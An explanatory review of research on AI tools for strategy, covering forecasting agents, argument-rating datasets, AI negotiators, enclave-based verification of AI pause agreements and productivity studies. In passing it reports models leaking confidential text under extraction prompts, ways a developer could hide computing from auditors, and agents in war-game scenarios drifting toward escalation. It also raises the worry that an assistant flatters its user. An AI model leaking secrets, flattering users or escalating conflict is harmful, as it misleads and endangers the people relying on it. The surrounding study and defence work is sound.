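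Forethought thinks preparation could bring useful AI macrostrategy forward by three to six months, and that even this could matter enormously. If crunch time lasted a year, that would be a quarter to half of it. Forethought gives no calculation for its estimate of how much time preparation could save.

To prepare, researchers would collect training data, write benchmarks and build scaffolds for strategic reasoning. They would also need an improved version of journals and peer review, through which AI researchers could build on each other's work. Human managers would practise getting the most out of each new model, so that they could use the important ones well when they arrived. Forethought also wants a very large budget for inference, agreements that secure early access to future models, and a reputation good enough for decision-makers to listen to the results.

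A hundredfold increase in output would produce more papers than anyone could read. If the field now writes 200 serious papers a year (an invented number), it would then write 20,000, and someone who read four every working day would need 20 years to read one year's output. The plan therefore depends on AI that can tell good arguments from bad ones, and Forethought lists models that rate arguments among the tools worth building now.

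### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues began collecting the data for such models. They reasoned that people who will never agree on whether utilitarianism is true can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. Their dataset's first version contains 951 critiques of 442 short arguments or longer essays, on subjects from AI safety and decision theory to voting systems. The sources include books, blogs, students' coursework and AI models.

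The raters gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. Six measured how central the point under attack was, how strongly the critique attacked it, how much of the critique was correct, how clear it was, how much of it was irrelevant, and whether it kept to one issue. The seventh was an overall score. Emery Cooper rated all but five of the critiques, and five other people rated some of the same critiques again. Rating a short critique took them about 5 to 15 minutes.

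One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters gave nearly full marks to a different critique, that the second premise already implies that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

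The team measured the distance between raters as a weighted average of the differences between their scores, so 0 means perfect agreement. On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 away from Cooper's first ratings, while those of GPT-5, the best model in 2025, were 0.208 away. In a separate test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. Afterwards, each person's ratings were within 0.07 of the group's average, while GPT-5's were 0.169 away. Before the discussion, no person's ratings had been more than 0.127 from that average.

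Only three large disagreements remained, one about how compelling a certain intuition was. Raters with opposite views of a conclusion could still agree on how strong a critique of it was. This is good evidence that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions, at least among people who know each other's way of thinking. A different group might well read the same texts differently, and a model trained on these ratings would mostly learn to match Emery Cooper's. Models can also predict some of the ratings from style, because the team's own long critiques are almost always strong and model-written critiques are disproportionately weak.

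The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. It makes up 60% of an index that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published in August in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). Epoch AI explains that a model's score on this part is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. A perfect judge would score only about 85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. Multiple-choice questions in decision theory make up another 20% of the index, and consistency checks make up the remaining 20%. For example, a model shouldn't rate "A and B are both true" as more likely than "A is true".

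The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024. The decision theory questions have definite answers, and Claude Fable 5 already got 98% of them right. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start approaching the ceiling on the argument ratings about a year later. The index doesn't yet measure how well models come up with their own arguments, which macrostrategy would also require.

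Forethought thinks training would need dozens of times more human ratings than the 1,458 in the first version. Three dozen times as many, at 15 minutes each, would take about 13,000 hours, or seven people working full-time for a year. A large funder could afford that, but finding seven people with good enough judgement may be harder. Forethought suggests looking among graduate students in philosophy and similar fields.

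### Forecasting with a frozen library

Forecasting also requires judgement, but forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) examines why some AI forecasters do better than others. It introduces Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 questions from October 2025 about events up to the end of that year, mostly in politics, policy, economics and the courts. The researchers saved about 10,000 web pages for each question when it was asked. Agents whose training ended before then could research the question as if the outcome were still unknown, and the researchers could run the test repeatedly.

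The agents' grade was the Brier score. If $p_i$ is the probability that an agent gives to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score over $N$ questions is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25. Always giving the overall frequency of "yes" on these questions would score about 0.198, based on the published results. The table shows how four agents scored when they did their own searches and how the same models scored when given identical research summaries.

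| Model | Own research | Same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was clearly the best of the four models when it could search, but Gemini was the best when all four had the same evidence, so Opus's lead came from its research. A team that gives agents its own documents may want a different model from a team that lets them search.

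*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) criticises fixed collections of this kind because an agent can't find anything that the collection's creators didn't save. That could hide some differences in research skill. This limit doesn't seem to have held the agents back much here, since the best of them were more accurate than earlier agents with access to the live web.

Liptay and colleagues also built a stronger forecaster, which averages several runs, uses forecasts for related questions and corrects known biases. On the 1,367 questions that both could answer, it scored 0.119 to Opus's 0.130. It cost $1.68 per question, compared with $0.55 for Opus. An improvement of 0.01 is equivalent to raising the probability given to the right answer from 50% to 100% on one question in 25.

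In 38% of the stronger forecaster's explanations, one of the three most prominent features was discussion of how it might be wrong, compared with 10% for Opus. The stronger forecaster also gave more room to other points of view and to unlikely events. Part of the difference may come from the format, because only the stronger forecaster had a set structure for its explanations. Telling an agent to imitate good forecasters may not help. Opus got the same score, 0.131, with a long prompt full of forecasting advice as with a simple one.

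Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. These errors were often about what leaders wanted and whether they would do what they had announced. Most of the other forecasts were sensible but turned out to be wrong.

Nigeria's university lecturers, for example, had begun a two-week warning strike, and their union's president threatened that the next one would be total. Opus put the chance of a new strike of at least a week by the end of the year at 72%. It had read that the union still had to meet and decide, but left this out of its conclusion. The stronger forecaster gave a 30% chance, citing progress in the talks, the union's habit of giving the government a few weeks' grace, and the universities' Christmas closure. The union suspended the strike and signed an agreement in December.

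Opus gave a long-stalled Brazilian environmental bill a 30% chance of passing the lower house, because the house had repeatedly scheduled votes on it and never held them. The bill passed 12 days before Brazil hosted the UN climate summit. None of the agent's 17 searches had mentioned the summit. In a second run, the agent came across the summit but still gave only 35%.

People working on AI treaties constantly have to judge threats and motives like these. The experts looked only at forecasts that had gone badly, so they would have missed cases where Opus was right for the wrong reason.

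Newer models have closed much of the stronger forecaster's lead. FutureSearch, the company where Liptay and colleagues work, tested agents in summer 2026 on 2,386 new questions. Its best system, which combines several agents, beat Claude Opus 5 by only 0.005. Opus 5's training ended close to the date of the questions, which may have helped it a little, though several checks found no sign that it knew the outcomes. A small organisation probably has little reason to build its own forecasting scaffold.

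### A tournament of business ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested how well language models judge new projects, as investors do. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody could know the results yet. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and the researchers turned its answers into a ranking. They also asked 346 managers recruited online to make the same kind of comparison, and three investors with MBAs to rank all 30 projects without using any technology.

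The human rankings correlated with the amounts the projects finally raised at between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, against roughly 60% for the strongest human forecaster. Combining several models didn't beat Gemini alone, and neither did combining models with people.

The models did far better than the people, but on only 30 projects. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The models also had to predict how much a crowd of backers would like something, and their training data includes an enormous amount of what crowds like. Choosing between two biosecurity projects is different because the better one may never have a visible success.

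### Agents against expert forecasters

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which require more judgement than questions about economic data.

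Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, although they do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. Some AI systems might also be copying market prices. When an earlier model, GPT-4.5, could see those prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. Copying matters for existential risk because few of the important questions have an active market to copy from.

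On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about the next four months. In a contest on financial markets over roughly the same months, the best human finished ahead of FutureSearch's bot.

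Agents are at least close to the best human forecasters on short-term, precisely worded questions. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast can cost a few dollars and take ten minutes. Companies and governments have begun to buy AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the British startup Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for how its industry might be regulated, and has also worked for the British government.

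### The forecasts that strategy needs

A policy group wants to know what will change if it acts, and AI's success on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to questions of this kind. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten post based on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute in autumn 2026, reports that about a year earlier the institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins the election. The institute's experts believed that AI had improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters.

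Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead people about a policy's effect. Suppose that 80% of the countries that pass an AI incident law have just had a serious accident, compared with 10% of the countries that don't. In countries that have just had an accident, the risk of another is 50% without the law and 40% with it. In other countries, the risk is 10% without it and 8% with it. The law cuts the risk by a fifth in both groups. But a forecaster who knows only whether a country has passed the law should put the risk at 34% if it has and 14% if it hasn't, so the law appears to raise the risk.

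The remedy is to compare countries that are alike in other ways. Ten yes-or-no facts about a country make 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast. At 55 cents per forecast, agents could cover them all for about $560. At least one company already sells something similar, but no study has tested how well it works. The institute has started experiments with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the effect.

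Forecasters have found AI itself the hardest subject to predict. In summer 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when progress is this fast. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem because, according to the institute's experts, the forecaster just raises its estimates for every question about AI without working out the implications.

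Long-range questions have the same weakness. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. It supported this with good reasons, such as the 200 or more viruses that cause colds and the cost of cleaning indoor air, but added that halving the rate would be extraordinarily hard without a large acceleration from AI. Anyone who expects such an acceleration before 2040 would want a separate forecast for that case, and nobody yet knows how far to trust that forecast.

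### Surrendered judgement

Good forecasts could tempt people to stop thinking for themselves. In the chapter *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND, imagines governments that leave the pursuit of national advantage to AI models. He warns of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over tiring and uncertain thinking to a machine. In his experiments, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini played out strategic scenarios and reacted to one another's moves. The results suggested a future in which agents trade dozens of moves a day and even models that understand the danger of escalation get drawn towards conflict. Leaders might then be afraid to step in because events would be moving too fast for them.

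Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because he tried only a few scenarios with a few models. It doesn't show that governments will give up control. But the temptation he describes doesn't depend on machine speed. An analyst at a small nonprofit with a week to spare can give in to it just as easily if she is tired and the agent's report is well written.

Optimists think the gains from using agents for this work outweigh the losses. Dan Schwarz, who co-founded FutureSearch, told Hürriyet Daily News that by 2030 today's decision-making would look like "complete Stone Age thinking". Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that human judgement matters less than it seems, because people often rely on it when a proper analysis would take too long, and an AI can do a week's research in half an hour.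 The Kickstarter tournament supports this view, because adding people to the best model did not improve its accuracy.

The optimists have a strong case for using agents to make predictions that can later be scored. If an agent has a better record than an analyst at predicting whether bills pass, she should usually use its forecast instead of her own. Their evidence is much less relevant to deciding which bill to support, what to offer the other side, or whether the group is asking the right question, and nobody scores those judgments. *Tetlock Among the Machines* itself suggests that the main challenge may be working out how to use forecasts, now that accurate ones are easier to get.

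How people work with an AI also affects how much they think. Csaszar and colleagues cite an experiment by Camuffo and others in which the design of an AI assistant determined whether its users examined its advice critically or simply delegated to it. A result from the dataset of arguments suggests that reviewing one's own first judgments is a simple precaution. Emery Cooper's ratings in the shared test were at first 0.123 away from the group's final average, on average, and 0.077 away after she reviewed most of them. She had the best models' ratings beside her during the review, but felt that they helped little compared with the second look itself.

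An analyst can therefore write down and reread her own forecast and reasons before opening the agent's. She can then spend her time on any large differences between the two. In the Nigerian case, someone who knew that the universities close for Christmas could have asked the agent why it hadn't mentioned this.

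## Tools for negotiation, verification and shared information

Two AI developers may keep racing even if both want to slow down. To agree on a pause, each would have to reveal how long a pause it could accept, and the other could exploit that information. If they did agree, neither could easily check that the other had stopped. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes AI tools for both problems, and Forethought has also proposed tools that would give everyone the same facts to argue from.

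| Tool | What goes in | What the AI does | What comes out | Why people might trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation assistant | Each side's aims, limits and documents | Searches many possible agreements | A proposed deal and its trade-offs | Each side has its own agent, and a neutral party runs the mediator |
| Confidential verification | One side's secret records and a list of agreed questions | Looks for evidence that the side kept its promises | Answers, and a judgement of how complete the access was | The other side never sees the records, and the auditor deletes its copy |
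| Public reliability record | A public figure's or organisation's past statements | Compares claims, predictions and promises with what happened | A rating | Anyone can check the statements and the outcomes |
| Public forecasts | A question from any user | Researches it and estimates a probability | The probability and the reasons | Earlier forecasts have a public score |
| AI chief of staff | The user's messages, plans and preferences | Organises work, gives advice and deals with other agents | Advice and finished errands | It works for the user |

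### Negotiation assistants

In Forethought's design, each side's agent reads the background documents, asks its user about anything unclear and then talks to a neutral mediator. The mediator hears private information from both sides in confidence and looks for deals that both would like. This could help most where there are many issues to trade off. A treaty with 12 open clauses and three options for each has 531,441 possible versions, far more than diplomats could discuss.

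Simple versions of these tools already work. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting them. The employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard identical to the one its buyer already owned.

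In parallel runs of the same market, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 more as a seller than Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Yet people rated both models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed runs, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. A small country with a cheap model might therefore do badly in talks with a rich country without noticing.

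People may also fail to use good advice. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI advisor that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own moves, and one with a delegate that could act alone. Of the players, 44% liked the advisor best and only 19% the delegate, but only delegates significantly raised the groups' total gains. With an advisor or coach, players often changed or ignored the AI's better offers. Delegates also raised by 21.6% the gains of players who were bargaining without AI. The paper suggests letting a delegate act but giving its user a limited time to veto the deal. That seems reasonable for a meeting schedule, but a government will want to approve every clause of a treaty, and may lose some of the benefit by doing so.

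AI mediators have had less clear success with angry people. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played the seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the buyer. The AI mediator took 38% of its opportunities to suggest a trade-off, while untrained human mediators took 7%, and only the AI significantly reduced the sellers' negative emotions. But talks failed in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance. Professional mediators might have done much better than the untrained ones.

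Even a perfect mediator can't make both sides tell the truth. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rule can secure every worthwhile deal when each side's limit is private, joining is voluntary and nobody subsidises the result. Suppose that a seller's lowest acceptable price $c$ and a buyer's highest $v$ are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A deal is worthwhile whenever $v > c$, which is half the time. But each side can get a better price by exaggerating, so the best possible rule allows a deal only when

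$$v \ge c + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

This happens 28% of the time. The rule still captures 84% of the possible gains, because the deals it misses are the least valuable. A reader commenting on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* warns against relying on reassuring results from models with only a few possible valuations, since real bargainers can have many.

*LLMs as trusted mediators*, an untested proposal, applies the idea to AI developers. Each developer would send its true position to a model in a sealed computing environment. The model would report whether a deal was possible and on what minimum terms. If no deal was possible, it would delete everything. However, even a "no deal" answer reveals something about the other side's position. If a developer could keep resubmitting different pause lengths, seven yes-or-no answers would narrow its rival's limit from a one-year range to a three-day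 range. Each side should therefore get only one attempt, or very few. The proposal also does not settle how anyone would know whether the parties kept the deal.

### Verification without disclosure

The sealed environment is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts the enclave's data in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software inside. Before sending any secrets, outsiders check this against the fingerprint of the program they approved. They still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust it not to conspire with the company running the computer.

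*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the first use of an enclave to test a company's secret model with an outsider's secret questions. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with its own prompts about harmful content. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI institute had used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that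 built the software for both trials.

The 2026 pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. The company owned the model and the cloud computers, and its services signed and checked the report on the enclave's software. The model also used some proprietary code that nobody outside Google could inspect, which AVERI knew and accepted. This arrangement may be enough for partners who want the test to succeed, but rivals would probably insist on hardware that neither of them runs.

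An enclave also can't stop the model inside from revealing secrets in its answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, gave three small models confidential texts and asked questions designed to extract them. Two models revealed secret details every time, and the third 57% of the time. Extra training and a second model that screened the answers cut leaks to 1–5%, even counting paraphrases. The screening added about 9 seconds to answers that had taken 2 or 3 seconds, or 38 seconds when the second model had to rewrite them. The defence also needed a list of the secrets in advance, which would be hard to write for a whole company.

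Suppose two fictional AI developers, Aster and Birch, agree to a six-month pause. During the pause, neither will train a model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, or release a model that scores above an agreed limit on a research institute's secret test of how much a model can help with biological weapons. An AI auditor will tell each company only whether the other kept these terms. The table shows how the audit of Aster proceeds.

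| Step | What happens | Possible in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the questions | Both companies agree on exact questions and allow three answers: "kept", "broken" and "can't tell" | Yes |
| Approve the software | Both companies inspect the auditor's code and check the enclave's fingerprint | Mostly, though some code in Google's pilot stayed secret |
| Run the secret test | Aster loads its model, the institute loads its questions, and only the score comes out | Yes for a small model. The largest models need many linked machines, which the pilot did not try |
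| Match the model | Aster's servers prove that customers are using the model the institute tested | Not part of the pilot |
| Read the records | The auditor searches Aster's logs, budgets and messages for a forbidden training run | Only as a prototype that answers questions about much smaller collections of text |
| Check for missing records | Inspectors account for Aster's chips and look for hidden computing | Not reliably |
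| Report and delete | The enclave releases the three-way answer and erases the rest | Yes |

Missing records are the hardest problem, because an enclave protects whatever Aster puts into it but can't detect what Aster leaves out. If Aster has a million chips that each do $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, and its records cover 95% of them, the other 50,000 could reach the limit in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{50{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

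or 58 days. Aster could reach it three times during the pause.

The companies also need to decide how to treat a "can't tell" result. A developer that has broken the agreement would much rather hide its files and get "can't tell" than "broken", so the agreement should treat a long refusal of access as a breach. If the auditor checked each company every week and wrongly reported a breach in 1% of these checks, with independent errors, two honest companies would have a 41% chance of at least one false accusation in six months. This is a good reason to have people review any accusation before either company ends the pause.

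The slowest part of the pilot was getting people to agree on contracts and review code. Computing power is a lesser obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of an enclave below 5%, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that protected models can run almost as fast as unprotected ones. It is less certain whether states should rely on enclaves. Gloria Z (2026) says in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that it is unclear whether their security assumptions are acceptable for verifying AI agreements. Duddu and He didn't test attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

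*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, therefore recommends combining technical checks with audits, intelligence and whistleblowers. Amodo is building a pilot system that checks declared work by recomputing it. For Aster and Birch, a whistleblower could be more useful than a better auditor, because an employee may know about a data centre that is missing from the files.

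### Shared facts and personal assistants

A public reliability record would make broken promises easier to notice. If a developer promised to publish a safety report before every release, software could find the promise, compare the dates and update the developer's rating. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from people being more careful once they know software will check their statements. It suggests starting with the predictions of well-known commentators, and perhaps selling ratings of companies' statements to investors.

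The rating would have to account for difficulty. Otherwise, a commentator who only predicts the winners of safe parliamentary seats will look more reliable than one who tries to predict wars. Mistaken ratings could also harm innocent people. Forethought proposes a right of reply for a related tool that would check institutions' public claims against their internal records. It suggests first testing the tool on old cases whose documents are now public, such as the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron.

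Forecasts are closer to ready, since companies already sell accurate short-term ones. Forethought wants a platform where anyone can get a forecast. It hopes that a forecaster with a strong record could bring rivals' expectations closer together, which might help two governments that disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous. But a public forecast can also make things worse. In Carlsmith's example, each of two countries has good reason to race if it expects the other to, so a forecast that both will probably race could help start the race.

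Forethought's *Strategic awareness tools* also describes software that explores the likely results of different decisions, and software that analyses public information for everyone. The second kind could look for violations of treaties or sanctions. Forethought warns against using it to reveal military weaknesses, because that could make war more likely.

An AI chief of staff would combine the jobs of assistant and adviser. Forethought expects such agents to become widespread soon and wants somebody to build one that helps users act on their considered preferences rather than their impulses. For example, it might suggest waiting a day before sending an angry reply to a rival organisation. But training an agent to serve a person's deeper interests rather than flatter them is an unsolved problem, and somebody has to decide which preferences count as considered. Users may also not notice when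 their agent is bad, judging by the Anthropic employees who got worse deals and were still content with them.

### Too few projects to support

Builders who like the general idea have complained that they can find few, if any, applications they would wholeheartedly support. A call for more datasets and better interfaces doesn't help them much if nobody can say which product needs the data or interfaces. Forethought itself isn't yet confident which coordination tools are best.

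The complaint is fair for most of the tools described here, although double-blind testing now has real users. OpenMined needed nearly a decade, more than 400 contributors and several years of support from the funder Coefficient Giving to get that far. Companies will pay for faster negotiation, but Forethought expects confidential monitoring to need money from governments and philanthropists, because the costs come early and the benefits go to everyone. Forethought suggests that builders of negotiation tools start with a small pilot in their own organisation, even one about the office thermostat. This would show them whether people want to use the tool before they spend years on it, though the pilot itself won't reduce existential risk.

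### Collusion, threats and permanent mistakes

Tools that help rivals trust each other can also help criminals. Forethought warns that small groups could use them to gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. Companies might secretly fix prices, AI developers might collude against the public, and conspirators might plan a coup. As safeguards, Forethought favours transparent tools, wide access and careful choice of which versions to build. It also argues that somebody will build these tools anyway, so cautious people should start early. With enclaves, the parties can publish their agreement and the auditor's code while keeping only the data secret. A competition authority could then confirm that Aster and Birch had agreed to a pause rather than to fix prices.

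Binding commitments can also make extortion more effective. If a government threatens a cyberattack that would also hurt its own economy, the victim might reasonably call its bluff. The threat becomes believable if software will launch the attack automatically unless the victim pays, and the government avoids any harm from the attack if the victim gives in. The victim's best defence may be to commit first to never paying. If both sides commit before learning of the other's commitment, the attack goes ahead even though neither wanted it. Forethought fears a race to make such threats but gives no specific remedy. A platform could accept only commitments that everyone affected has agreed to, such as a deposit that Aster loses if it breaks the pause. This would keep extortion off that platform, but it wouldn't stop a government from building its own.

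People might also lock in important choices before they know enough to choose well, for instance about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of space. Forethought proposes software that reads a draft constitution or treaty, predicts how people could exploit it and suggests safer wording. It wants wide access to this software, because a group planning a coup could use the same analysis to find weaknesses. Its design for automated arbitration lets the parties appeal to human auditors and ultimately to the courts. Expiry dates are a simpler protection. People often make agreements long-lasting because negotiating them is slow and expensive, so if AI makes negotiation cheap, Aster and Birch can renew their pause every six months instead of signing a permanent one.

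## How large the gains are and what limits them

Most tools for negotiation and verification are still prototypes, but people have used agents to write code and analyse data long enough to try to measure how much they help. At one extreme, programmers worked more slowly with AI, and at the other, staff at an AI company feel 12 times as productive. Models improved a great deal between those two results, but people also measured different things, and many of the results are guesses.

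### Faster tasks and more valuable work

Speed uplift and value uplift differ because people change what they do once AI speeds up some tasks. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and making changes to a program. Without AI, each document or change takes her an hour. AI doubles her speed on the program but doesn't help with the documents. If she still produces four documents and four program changes, she finishes in six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If she still works eight hours and splits them equally, she produces four documents and eight program changes. That work would have taken her 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%.

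The gain in value lies between the two. Her four extra program changes are worth something, but before AI she chose not to spend four more hours on such changes, so they are probably worth less than four hours of her time. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of program changes, as METR assumes for illustration, she gains 41%. More generally,

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

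where old tasks are those a person would do without AI and new tasks are those she chooses once she has it. The three figures move apart as AI gets faster. If it made her five times as fast on the program, they would be 67%, 124% and 200%.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, an analyst's agent might build an interactive map of AI laws in an hour, and she could truthfully report that it would have taken her three weeks by hand. That is a speed uplift of 120. But if she would never have spent three weeks on a map, her organisation has gained much less than three weeks of work.

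The philosopher Toby Ord has criticised the assumptions METR's economists make about how people value their output. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the economists admit to simplifying but reply that the ordering holds under broader assumptions. A more practical weakness is that Cunningham and Whitfill, in *Formal Uplift* (2026), assume people choose their tasks to get the most value from their time. Somebody who spends all day building software with agents because it is fun isn't doing that, and her value uplift could be below all three figures.

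A team can estimate its own gain by recording how it divides its time among different kinds of work. Cunningham (2025) explains that the shares of time before and after AI show how readily people replace one kind of work with another, information that most estimates lack. Few teams kept such records before they had AI, so most would have to rely on memory for the earlier shares.

### What technical workers report

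Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of respondents' work with AI, such as how many copies of the respondent without AI a team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2. For a nonprofit of ten people, a gain in value of that size would be like adding four to ten colleagues, while the speed figure would suggest adding 20.

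Respondents thought their gains were growing. Their median estimate of value uplift was 1.3 for March 2025 (in retrospect), 2 for March 2026, and 2.5 for March 2027 (a forecast).

METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR slightly favours the explanation that its staff give more realistic answers because they know how badly people have misjudged AI's effect before. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. If AI does help less with METR's work, the same may be true for other organisations that work on existential risk, because their work may resemble METR's more than a software company's.

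The sample was not representative. METR found people through the code-sharing site GitHub, university directories, the social network X and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. AI enthusiasts may well have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire, even though METR paid most respondents. METR also looked closely at seven people who had given answers of ten or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only one of the seven clearly seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work.

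The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which is some evidence that respondents' answers are sincere. METR treats this evidence as weak, partly because the question was hypothetical and partly because an employer gets much of the benefit of a faster employee.

### Why the trials gave no reliable figure

A trial in early 2025 had taught METR's staff to distrust such reports. According to eWeek's *Surprise*, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they regularly contributed to, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had sped them up by 20%.

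The measured slowdown is out of date, because most of the developers were using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers' misjudgement is more worrying, because they could not tell whether AI had helped or hindered them on work they had just done, and there is no obvious reason why better models would make them better judges. Developers also chose which tasks to submit. One wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as big open-ended tasks where AI might have helped more.

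In August 2025, METR began a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) considers the result unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Others had trouble reporting how long a task took because they did other things while their agents ran.

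In the raw data, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated an overall speed-up of 6%, with 12% on tasks that developers expected AI to help with and 25% for the developer who gained most, but no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted.

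Records of real work avoid this problem but can overstate the gain. METR treated the time savings it estimated from its staff's Claude Code transcripts as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because people who finish the tasks they give to AI ten times faster don't necessarily create ten times as much value. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its estimates of the human effort behind AI-assisted code, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. METR's later pilot with Claude Fable 5 gave everyone the same research task, so nobody could choose one that made the gain look larger, but it couldn't measure how people would rearrange their whole job.

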